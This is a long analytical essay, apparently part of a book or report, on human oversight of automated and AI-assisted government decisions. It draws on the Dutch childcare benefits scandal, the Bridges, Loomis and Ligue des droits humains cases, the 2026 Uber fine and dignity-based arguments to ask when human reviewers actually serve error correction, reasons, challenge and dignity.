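The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that people may fail to use discretion they have. Parents could claim an allowance for most of their childcare costs and had to pay the rest. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received 8,000 euros and couldn't account for 200 euros of her share might have to repay all 8,000.

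From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores without seeing why the model had scored them highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Fraud investigators also acted without a score. They stopped payments to some 300 parents at one childminding agency before establishing what each parent had done.

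Staff who reviewed a high score could examine the application, but they couldn't test the reason for the suspicion. They also didn't think they could reduce a repayment that was out of proportion to the mistake. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, supported the strict reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount, although the wording of the statute had not changed.

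Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards the parents at the childminding agency and should compensate them. Her managers had the power to act on this advice but didn't. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

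Robodebt removed checks that officials used to make, but the Dutch system had officials, appeals and judges throughout. The Dutch officials and judges failed together because they shared a mistaken belief about what the law allowed. Another reviewer with the same instructions would hardly have helped. A statutory clause requiring proportionate repayments would have protected parents whether or not a sympathetic official read their file.

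### Finding out enough

Even an official who uses her own discretion can act unlawfully if she knows too little. In English law this follows from *Tameside*, a 1976 case. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in a hurry while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools.

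Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so his order failed.

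In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) applies this duty to officials who rely on AI. Huq argues that if an AI system materially influences a decision, a public authority must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

At the benefits agency, the official would have to ask whether this deposit was a one-off, and someone would also have to ask whether the system handles back payments properly. The official would struggle to answer the second question from a single file. A manager can answer it once, by running the system on old claims that contain back payments, and share the results with every official. The authority can divide the work this way because the duty belongs to the authority.

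The courts require fairly little of such inquiries. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into. A judge will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further checks would have been sensible. In *Balajigari*, an immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that having the relevant information matters more when the authority has wider discretion.

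Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an authority relies heavily on the system. An agency that never tested its system might lose under either approach. The disagreement would matter if the agency had tested it poorly, for example on 50 claims, none of which involved a back payment. A judge who asks only whether a reasonable authority could have been satisfied might let the decision stand, while a judge applying Craig's stricter review might not.

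English judges have already refused, under a different duty, to accept a human check as a substitute for understanding the system. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, in which officers looked at each match before anyone acted on it. The court thought this an important safeguard, but held that the force had still breached its equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. An officer at a camera van sees too few matches to discover such a bias.

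### Reasons

The claimant can't challenge the stoppage effectively if he doesn't know what it was based on. A letter that says only "Our records show undeclared income" gives him almost no information. If the letter says that the agency treated 1,200 euros received in May as monthly earnings, he can send the document showing that the money was back pay.

The Court of Justice ruled on explanations of this kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court held that whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how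 far different data would have changed the result. If the company says the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

This right depends on the decision being automated, so adding a human reviewer can leave the claimant worse off. If the official really decides, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the agency may no longer owe the claimant this explanation of the system. Huq notes that the UK's specific safeguards for automated decisions also stop applying once human involvement is meaningful, even if AI shaped the outcome.

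Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap in the EU. It covers decisions, including those made by an official, that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system, and it applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The table compares these rights.

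| Source of the right | What the claimant can learn | If an official really decides |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 15 and 22 of the EU's GDPR | How the system used his data to reach the result | The right may no longer apply |
| Article 22C of the UK's GDPR | Information about the automated decision | The right no longer applies |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The right still applies |

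Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and other laws can restrict it. It doesn't expressly require the detail that *Dun & Bradstreet* does. An agency might answer that the system flagged the claim, an official reviewed it, and the main element was undeclared income. It is uncertain whether a court would call that "meaningful". National administrative law may still require fuller reasons for a benefits decision.

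Good reasons do not always require an official. Software that applies an income limit can state the limit, the recorded income and the rule, and the claimant can check all three. A judgement about hardship is different, because whoever made it has to explain why the rent did not outweigh the debt. An official can give her reasons and respond to the claimant's. But if she confirmed the flag in a few seconds and a language model wrote three thoughtful paragraphs afterwards, the letter contains a justification that nobody considered when the payment stopped. Officials could also write such letters without AI, and the time stamps may be the only way to tell that the reasons came later.

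### The hearing

The claimant also needs a chance to reply, preferably before he loses the money. For the misread back payment, software could handle much of this by notifying him of the flag, accepting the document and recalculating. An official is more useful when the claimant doesn't know which facts matter. If he says he "never got the money", she can ask whether it went to a former partner's account.

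Hearing an objection is of little use unless the listener can change the result. Even a kind call-centre worker who reads out the reason for the stoppage is only relaying it. The official who confirmed the flag can change the result but may be inclined to defend her decision, so a colleague should hear the objection where possible.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system as monitoring and technical intervention, though they serve a different purpose. The operator needs enough information and time to intervene. The person affected needs to know that AI played a part, understand enough to dispute it, and have an effective way to pursue the dispute. An agency can meet one set of needs and not the other, for example if it employs excellent reviewers but sends letters that recipients can't understand.

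Complaints can't replace the earlier checks either. If the agency wrongly stops 100 payments and one claimant in four complains, even perfect hearings correct only 25 of the errors. The other 75 people get their money back only if the agency notices that many of the complaints involve back payments and rechecks every similar case. In Australia, tribunal members corrected individual cases, but the department did not go on to recheck similar ones.

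### Review by a court

Article 47 of the EU Charter entitles anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated to an effective remedy before a tribunal. The tribunal must be independent and impartial, and it must hold a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time. The benefits official can't be that tribunal because she works for the agency, but her review can leave a record that a court can examine.

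The Court of Justice connected human review with this right in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group over airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, national units automatically compare booking data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must review each match before the unit passes it to the police or another competent authority. According to the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), review showed that at least five out of six people identified by the automated comparison in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

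With a system this inaccurate, a reviewer doesn't need to be especially discerning to help. Suppose 500 of 600 matches are false. If she removes 400 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones, the police receive 190 names, nearly half of them worth pursuing. The 10 lost suspects might still matter a great deal. The court upheld the directive, but Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the court as saying that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of human verification.

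The reviewer has to look for discrimination as well as false matches. She must hold back a match if she finds nothing that supports a reasonable suspicion, or if she has reason to believe the processing led to a discriminatory result. States must give reviewers objective criteria for this review, and the units must keep records. The authorities that receive a match may not act against someone on the automated result alone. They must take the human review into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the automated result.

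The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the CJEU held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. The court was also concerned that nobody might be able to understand why such a system had produced a match. The reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger might be unable to show a court that the match was discriminatory.

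Under the ruling, a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria to him at that stage. If he sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake.

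The judgment interprets one directive, about what the court called a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime (quoted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19*), so it doesn't ban self-learning systems in benefits offices. A model that engineers train once and then freeze also differs from one that keeps changing its own criteria. But the argument from Article 47 is about opacity, so it could apply to a frozen model that nobody can explain.

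The Supreme Court of Wisconsin required much less in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting, including fleeing from an officer. At sentencing, the judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that the scores described groups instead of him.

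The court considered the judge's retained discretion enough to uphold Loomis's six-year prison sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and required warnings about the tool's limits, including the company's refusal to disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis could check the answers that went into the tool. The trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

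The best defence of the ruling is that Loomis had a lawyer, a public hearing and a judge who explained the sentence, far more than an airline passenger gets before an official acts on a match. But neither he nor the appeal court could examine how the tool had turned his answers into a score, and the judge was not well placed to know how much a high score had influenced the decision. Loomis had to rely on the judge's assurance that the score made no difference, while the European passenger can test the computer's part of the decision in court.

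### The Joint Committee's proposals

Britain's Parliament has heard a similar complaint about reviewers who only appear to make a difference. In September 2026, its Joint Committee on Human Rights finished an inquiry that had received more than 70 written submissions. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. It stresses that AI systems are opaque and that people often don't know when one affects them. People who don't know that a system affects them have no reason to ask for an explanation or go to court.

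In its announcement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for stronger rules on automated decisions and says the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not sufficient. As Crick describes the committee's test, the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a government department but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also be allowed to act on that view and be able to do so in the time available.

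Independence from the output is a demanding test, because nobody can observe what the official would have thought without the flag unless she assesses the claim before the flag appears. Under current UK law, agencies that failed a stricter test would also be making solely automated decisions, which they may usually do, and would owe claimants the safeguards in Article 22C. Some might decide that providing those safeguards was cheaper than employing reviewers. That could be better for a claimant who knows how to complain than having an official who signs every decision.

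The committee also wants to take some of the burden off the bodies that deploy AI systems. It found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to these deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and a duty to disclose the use of AI where it significantly affects people. Under the disclosure duty, a benefits agency would have to tell a claimant about the model even if an official made the final decision.

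None of this is law yet. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026, and Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that the reply had not appeared.

### Would consistent rules serve the law better?

Someone could object that this focus on officials misunderstands the rule of law, which requires that people know the rules in advance and that the state apply them equally. A program treats identical claims identically, whatever the time of day. An official with discretion can surprise a claimant who did everything the rules seemed to require. On this argument, replacing the official with a well-tested program would bring the agency closer to government by law.

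The philosopher John Tasioulas discusses this objection as it applies to judges in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He thinks the debate about AI judges has focused too much on outputs, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and neglected the process that leads to them. In his view, the process should also be explainable, somebody should be answerable for it, and it should involve reciprocity between the judge and the person judged. He treats the lack of these features as a drawback to weigh, not a reason never to replace judges with machines, and it may matter less in a parking dispute than in a criminal trial.

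In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defended a view much closer to the objection. He argues that we should be willing to accept an AI judge if expert evaluators find its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges, however it produced them. An opinion that answers the loser's arguments provides much of what Tasioulas means by explainability, but it is less clear that it provides answerability. If the claimant's appeal fails because of a mistake, the claimant can't ask a persuasive text to account for it, and someone who chose the system can account only for that choice.

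The two official inquiries complicate the objection further. Robodebt consistently applied averaging to hundreds of thousands of people, so one legal mistake affected them all. Consistency serves legality only if the program contains the right rule. Turning a statute into code also means choosing between possible readings, so a programmer may settle a question that belongs to the legislature or the courts. In the Netherlands, however, people applied a harsh reading very consistently for years, and keeping officials in the process did not guarantee that anyone would question the rule.

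One legal advantage of automated rules is that their mistakes are easier to challenge. A mistake in a published rule is in one place, where a claimant's lawyer can find it and a single judgment can correct it for everyone, while a hundred officials may each misunderstand the rule a little differently. This advantage depends on the agency publishing the rule and applying the judgment to similar cases, and Robodebt's operators continued the scheme after losing cases. The advantage also shrinks if the system learns. If the agency retrains its model every night, identical claims may get different results on Monday and Tuesday, and no claimant could have known either rule in advance.

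The objection is therefore quite strong for decisions that follow from a clear rule and undisputed facts. The agency could automate them, as long as it gives reasons, hears replies and accepts correction by a court. The objection is weaker where the statute leaves a choice. A program can make that choice consistently only after someone has decided what counts as hardship and how much it matters. A claimant whose circumstances that person overlooked still needs to reach someone who has the power to decide differently.

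## Dignity and the claim to be judged by a person

Suppose the benefits agency's software correctly works out that a claimant received 400 euros too much. The law fixes how she must repay it, and the agency's letter sets out the calculation. An official will hear any objection and can change the result. The claimant checks the figures and agrees with them. Some lawyers and philosophers think the agency has still wronged her, because no person made the decision. They usually explain this in terms of dignity, the worth that everyone has as a human being.

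Their claim is hard to test against real complaints because these tend to involve a mistake as well. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her story is a good argument for having people check automated decisions, but it does not show that a correct automated refusal would have wronged her.

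### The Uber fine

European data protection law treats the absence of a person as a breach in itself. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights group took the complaints to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and the Dutch authority handled them because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

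Uber's software temporarily closed drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that the software also removed drivers permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

Uber's automated deactivation of drivers was a breach whether or not it had picked the right drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations counted as automated decisions "due to the complete absence of human intervention". PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, saying the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The software checked for fraud, including needless detours taken to inflate fares. A driver who did this has the same legal complaint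 as one who took a detour to avoid a traffic jam.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reports that Uber says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. If the courts accept the second claim, the permanent removals may be lawful under this rule, although they harm drivers far more than a brief suspension does.

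The case shows what the law forbids but doesn't explain the reason for the ban. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, and its published summary does not divide the fine between the two breaches. Lawmakers might also ban such decisions purely as a precaution, since someone who loses their income overnight can't easily wait for an appeal. Anyone who defends the ban as a protection of dignity has to explain what a correctly suspended driver lost when nobody looked at the case.

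### People as objects

One explanation is that an automated decision treats people as objects. Immanuel Kant argued that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends, and many later accounts of dignity build on this. A claimant can explain herself, promise to be more careful, or argue that a rule is unfair. A system that calculates a score from her records makes no use of these abilities, and treats her much as an engineer's software treats a pump that may be about to fail.

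Solove and Matsumi add that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable data, and that leaving out what can't be quantified changes the nature of the decision. They suggest that predicting the weather from numbers loses little, but that human lives are far more complex.

People reduce each other to numbers too. An official who refuses someone a benefit because her savings are ten euros over the limit also ignores her character and promises, but few of us would say that he has treated her as an object. Some fair procedures even depend on ignoring what distinguishes people. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, point out that we may prefer full automation for high-stakes lotteries, to keep out judgements about who deserves what. If a city draws lots for 50 nursery places among 400 families, no family can complain that nobody weighed its merits.

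It is also unclear who would be disrespecting the claimant. A scoring model has no attitude towards claimants, so any disrespect must come from the people who installed it. An agency that automates because it doesn't care whom it hurts treats claimants as objects. It is harder to say this of an agency that tests its system on difficult cases, explains the results and answers objections, even if no official opens most of the files.

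People use the word "dignity" to mean several things, so it doesn't settle the matter. In 2011, the legal scholar Leslie Meltzer Henry counted five meanings in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices alone. The most defensible version of the argument is that nobody should have to undergo a process in which nothing they say can make a difference. The claimant with the 400-euro debt can't make this complaint, because an official will listen to her and has the power to change the result.

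### Recognition

She may still want someone to understand what it is like to open that letter with two children in the next room, and to keep that in mind when deciding her case. Empathy can help an official discover relevant facts, but on this argument the official's understanding matters even if it changes nothing, much as visiting a grieving friend matters although it can't undo the loss. If recognition is something one person gives another, software can't provide it by producing a considerate letter, however well the letter reflects her circumstances.

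Wanting recognition is easy to confuse with wanting a human decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss a 2019 case in which a doctor, speaking by video link on a robot's screen, told a patient that he was dying. The family was upset, and a relative said that a human being should deliver such news. They objected to how they heard the prognosis, not to how anyone had reached it. A benefits agency could meet a similar objection by having someone telephone people with bad news, even if software had made the decision.

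A human decision doesn't guarantee recognition either. An official may despise claimants or be too rushed to think about them. Some claimants would rather not have a stranger look into their debts and marriage, so an agency that insisted on understanding everyone would humiliate some of the people it meant to respect.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a way to require some of the same care in decisions made by rule. It proposes three factors for judging whether a rule respects a person's right to be an exception: individualization, uncertainty and harm. The benefits agency might ask how much of the claimant's own situation its rule takes into account, how uncertain the result is, and how badly stopping her payments would hurt her. It could then hold off whenever stopping payments would be both doubtful and harmful. For the 400-euro debt, where there is no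 doubt and the harm is modest, the agency would probably not have to do anything more to meet this test. Anyone who thinks something is still missing must believe that recognition is valuable in itself.

It probably is, but that supports a fairly limited duty. When a decision upends your life, it is reasonable to want contact with someone who understands. It is much less plausible that every correct deduction requires an official to have thought about the person who pays it.

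### Judges who can be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on political grounds. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be open to judgement, an ideal they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day stand trial under the same law. She therefore judges with the thought that she could have been the defendant, and her verdict is a form of self-government by citizens. An AI judge will never stand trial, and they suggest, half jokingly, that the legal system won't be ready for one until it also has robot defendants.

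This argument doesn't depend on results, so improving the software doesn't weaken it. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call it a "deontic" reason, meaning one based on duty instead of consequences. They think it would justify keeping some human judgement even if machines produced better outcomes in every respect.

A sceptic can reply that role-reversibility is valuable only for its effects. People with power tend to exempt themselves from the rules, so it helps if they know that the same rules may apply to them. A machine has no interests of its own to favour. Citizens might instead secure restraint and equality by other means, such as voting on the rules it applies.

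Role-reversibility is also missing from some decisions that we already let people make. An immigration officer who turns a foreigner away will never face the same decision at her own border. If role-reversibility were a strict requirement, her decision would be as objectionable as a machine's. She might face a similar decision in another country, but under that country's law, so it would hardly count as self-rule. The argument fits criminal juries much better than border control. Benefits offices are somewhere in between, because an official could lose her job and claim benefits, although a senior judge is unlikely to.

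Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. Suppose the law lets an agency waive small debts. If the agency programs its software to waive everything under 500 euros, claimants with small debts have something close to an entitlement. If the software waives one debt in ten at random, the claimants it picks are merely lucky. In both cases, nobody who could have insisted on payment looks at the claimant and decides not to.

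This argument is persuasive for decisions such as sentencing, though legislatures can also show mercy through general rules, as when they pass an amnesty. It gives no reason to involve a person where the law doesn't allow mercy. People also distribute mercy unevenly, as Virginia's judges did between white and Black defendants. Defendants who were denied mercy had a complaint about unequal treatment, which showing mercy to others doesn't resolve.

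### A right to a better machine

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about individuals, and harmful effects on society. Huq concludes that none justifies a general right.

People are involved in every automated decision because they choose the model, the data and the threshold. Huq therefore argues that a right to a human decision is about when people are involved, so its defenders must explain why the timing matters. Their best answer is probably that nobody can respond to a claimant's plea before she has made it. But a hearing on request would meet that need, so this answer doesn't show that a person has to make the initial decision.

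Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which includes due process, privacy and equality as well as statistical calibration. A score is calibrated in the statistical sense if it matches how often the predicted thing happens, so that about 70% of claimants with a score of 0.7 were overpaid. Calibration alone would be too little to ask, because if 10% of all claimants were overpaid, a system that gave everyone a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who was overpaid.

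Adding equality requires a further choice. Suppose that, for every claimant, a high score means an 80% chance of overpayment and a low score means a 20% chance. The agency stops payments to all claimants with high scores.

| | Claimants with irregular earnings | Claimants with steady earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a high score | 500 | 200 |
| With a high score but not overpaid | 100 | 40 |
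| Not overpaid, whatever their score | 500 | 680 |
| Share of those not overpaid who lose their payment | 20% | about 6% |

The score is equally well calibrated for both groups, but a claimant who did nothing wrong is over three times as likely to lose her payment if her earnings are irregular. Officials who made equally good predictions would face the same problem, so this is not a reason to have humans decide, but it means someone has to specify which kind of equality the right protects.

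Huq's right also gives little to the people a good system gets wrong. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes the right as a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument more than a claim to a correct decision. A system that stops someone's payment by mistake may therefore still have fully respected this right, as long as such mistakes are rare enough.

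The same article argues for reviewing the tool as a whole, partly because individual appeals can create errors. Its example is wealthy parents who contest low grades that are correct. Suppose 50 students appeal and only 10 deserve better grades. If the reviewers correct 8 of those but also raise 12 grades that were right, there are four more wrong grades than before. This is a reason to train the reviewers and check their work, but it doesn't justify leaving a student with a grade that anyone can show to be wrong. Huq's right therefore works best alongside individual appeals.

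Huq would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where a decision requires an ethical or otherwise morally charged judgement. The second exception seems to cover most decisions in which mercy has a place, such as whether to stop a payment when a family will miss its rent. Huq and the defenders of human judgement therefore disagree mainly about routine decisions, and Huq has the better argument about decisions like the one on the 400-euro debt.

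### When the reviewer never meets the person

Many officials who review benefits decisions never meet the claimants. They see a record, a score and sometimes a letter. This distance weakens recognition most. An official can understand a good deal about a claimant by reading a letter attentively, but one who has only a tax record knows almost nothing about the person she is meant to recognise. The complaint about treating people as objects also still applies, because an official who sees only the data the software used treats the claimant in much the same way as the software did.

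Role-reversibility holds up better because it depends on the official's own position, and she lives under the same benefits law as the claimant whether or not they have met. But it is supposed to shape how she judges, and if she confirms flags every few seconds, she isn't judging the claimants' cases.

A reviewer can serve a claimant's dignity without meeting him, provided she receives his own account of what happened, has time to consider it, and can act on it. Without these conditions, an agency that says it employs her to protect claimants' dignity offers them only the appearance of a human decision.

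### A person who only appears to decide

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate two questions that people often confuse: whether a person actually influences the decision, and whether a person appears to. The table shows the four combinations, with examples from the benefits agency.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: an official hears the claimant and can cancel the stoppage | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk announces the result and can't change it |
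| **No person seems to be involved** | *Faux automation*: the letter looks computer-generated, but staff read the documents and decide | *Full automation*: software applies an income limit, and the letter makes this clear |

A skeuomorph is a feature of an older technology that designers keep as decoration, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. A person can be decorative in the same way. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at an American vehicle registration office who insists on a paper insurance card when the driver has a digital one. The driver may think a good argument or an emotional appeal will help because she is facing a human being, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

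The driver may feel humiliated when she realises she was pleading with someone who couldn't help. She may also lose a real chance to contest the decision. A benefits claimant who spends a week trying to persuade a powerless clerk, for example, may miss the deadline for appealing to someone with authority. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also identify a harm to the public, which can't properly debate whether it wants automated decisions if it believes that people are making them.

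There are decent reasons to have a person deliver automated decisions. A familiar arrangement may be easier to use, and bad news may be easier to bear when it comes from a person. Neither reason requires misleading the claimant. The clerk can explain that software made the decision and name the official who can change it.

Rubber-stamping is harder to fix, because the official has the power to help but never uses it. A claimant who tells her about his divorce and his debts has exposed his private life to someone who was always going to confirm the flag. He would have been better off with an openly automated decision. Similarly, drivers would have gained nothing if Uber had paid people to approve its suspensions without reviewing them. The Dutch authority seems to share this view. PPC Land reports that the authority's 2025 draft guidance calls for reviewers who have real power to overrule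 an algorithm and who use it when warranted.

Faux automation can also do harm. A claimant who thinks only a computer will read her message may reveal things she would hide from a stranger, or leave out an appeal for leniency that the official reading it would have granted.

### What people think is fair

Lat reports in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that some evidence shows people trust a human judge to be fairer than an AI one, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap. Huq cites *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of attitudes to algorithmic decisions by Reuben Binns and colleagues. Some people in the study thought it unfair to base an important automated decision on past data at all.

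People can prefer a human judge for different reasons. They may want more control, feel that judgement by an algorithm is morally wrong, or believe that experts know things an algorithm can't. They may not realise how well algorithms perform, or may forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. Only the moral objection is directly about dignity. Someone who thinks machines make more mistakes could change her mind on seeing the error rates.

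Researchers can't separate these reasons by asking people only which judge is fairer. In a better experiment, they would tell participants that the human and the machine make mistakes equally often, offer the same hearing and give the same reasons for their decisions. If participants still thought the human was fairer, that would be better evidence that they value human judgement for its own sake.

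Even then, the result would show what people believe, and they could be wrong. Majorities have often accepted unjust procedures they were used to. A preference for human judgement can also lead to worse results. In 2018, Huq reports, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Residents had good reason to distrust the city after lead contaminated their water, but the people who took over from the tool found far fewer defective pipes, so more stayed in the ground.

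The clearest evidence that perceived fairness can't settle the moral question is the case of the powerless clerk. If an agency puts a friendly clerk in front of a fully automated system, claimants may well rate the system's decisions as fairer, even though nobody has given their cases any more thought and the agency has misled them about who decides.

Agencies still have reason to care about how their decisions look. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that whether people accept an unfavourable decision as legitimate often depends on visible signs of a fair procedure. The law sometimes protects appearances for this reason, for instance by requiring an impartial judge to step aside if she might seem biased. An agency could reasonably offer claimants a conversation with an official because claimants value it, even if the agency doesn't believe that an automated decision wrongs them.

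Claimants would need to know about the offer, though. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, almost two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in, according to PPC Land. The simplest place to tell them is the letter that announces the decision.

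## Matching the form of oversight to its purpose

Each function of oversight requires particular people to act at a particular time. For example, a letter offering the claimant a conversation comes too late to prevent a mistake if her payment has already stopped. The table lists what each function needs at the benefits agency.

| Function | Who should act | When | Information and authority | What would show success |
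|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Officials for single claims, and an auditor for patterns | Before a stoppage takes effect, mainly where the system is unsure | Evidence the system lacked, and power to change the result | Fewer mistakes in total than the system makes alone |
| Judging values | Lawmakers or agency heads for thresholds, and an official for hardship nobody foresaw | Before the system starts work, and again before a serious stoppage | Forecasts of whom each threshold affects, the family's circumstances, and lawful discretion | Officials treat the same complete file alike, and the agency can defend its exceptions in public |
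| Carrying responsibility | The manager who chose the system, and an official where facts are disputed or the law leaves a choice | When the agency adopts or changes the system, and at the decision | Test results, enough time, and power to refuse or halt | A named person can explain the decision and could have prevented it |
| Giving reasons and allowing challenge | A colleague who did not make the first decision, then a court | As soon as the claimant objects, preferably before she loses money | The full grounds, including the system's part, and power to restore the payment | The agency corrects most wrongful stoppages, including those of people who never complained |
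| Respecting dignity | An official whom the claimant can reach | When she asks, and before the most serious decisions | Her own account, time to consider it, and power to act on it | Claimants know who decided, and what they say can change the result |

Some of these measures are much better than others. An auditor can count mistakes fairly objectively, because payslips show what people earned. Consistency in how officials treat hardship is a weaker measure, because they may all be harsh, so the agency also has to expose its exceptions to criticism.

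### When the purposes conflict

Suppose the system flags 10,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and the agency has 1,000 hours of officials' time. A real decision takes half an hour, so the officials can make 2,000. When they spend half an hour on each claim, they cancel 70% of the wrong flags they see and 1% of the correct ones.

If the agency only wants fewer mistakes, it should give the officials the 2,000 flags with the lowest confidence scores. If these include 70 of the 100 wrong flags, the officials correct 49 mistakes and add about 19 new ones, so the total falls from 100 to about 70.

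If the agency wants a person to make every serious decision, it should instead send officials the flags that would cost a family its whole payment in the week the rent is due. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, and the system is wrong about them as often as about any others. Only 20 of the flags the officials review are then wrong. They correct 14 of these mistakes but add about 20 of their own, so the total number of mistakes rises to about 106.

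If the system is no more certain about serious cases than about others, catching errors gives the agency little reason to prefer reviewing the serious ones. The 14 mistakes corrected that way would all have cost a family its rent, but so would about 10 of the 49 corrected under the first plan. The better reason is that, among the 1,980 correct flags, an official may decide that a family should repay in instalments, and can answer to the family for that decision.

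The agency could reduce the conflict by changing what happens after a flag. If it recovered money in instalments by default, perhaps only 400 flags would still put a whole payment at risk. The officials could decide those in 200 hours and spend the other 800 hours on the 1,600 least certain of the remaining flags. This might help claimants more than hiring reviewers would, and it would probably cost less.

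The purposes also conflict over what the official should know. Hiding the claimant's name and nationality gives her less opportunity to discriminate, but she can hardly listen to someone whose identity she isn't allowed to learn. The agency could have one official check the income figures in an anonymous file and another talk to the claimant about hardship.

### The double role

An official who must approve every stoppage is part of the process she is also supposed to watch. She learns things in that role that an outsider wouldn't know, such as which employers report wages late. But when she looks for problems, she is partly checking her own work, and an audit that found many wrongful stoppages would embarrass her as well as the system's provider.

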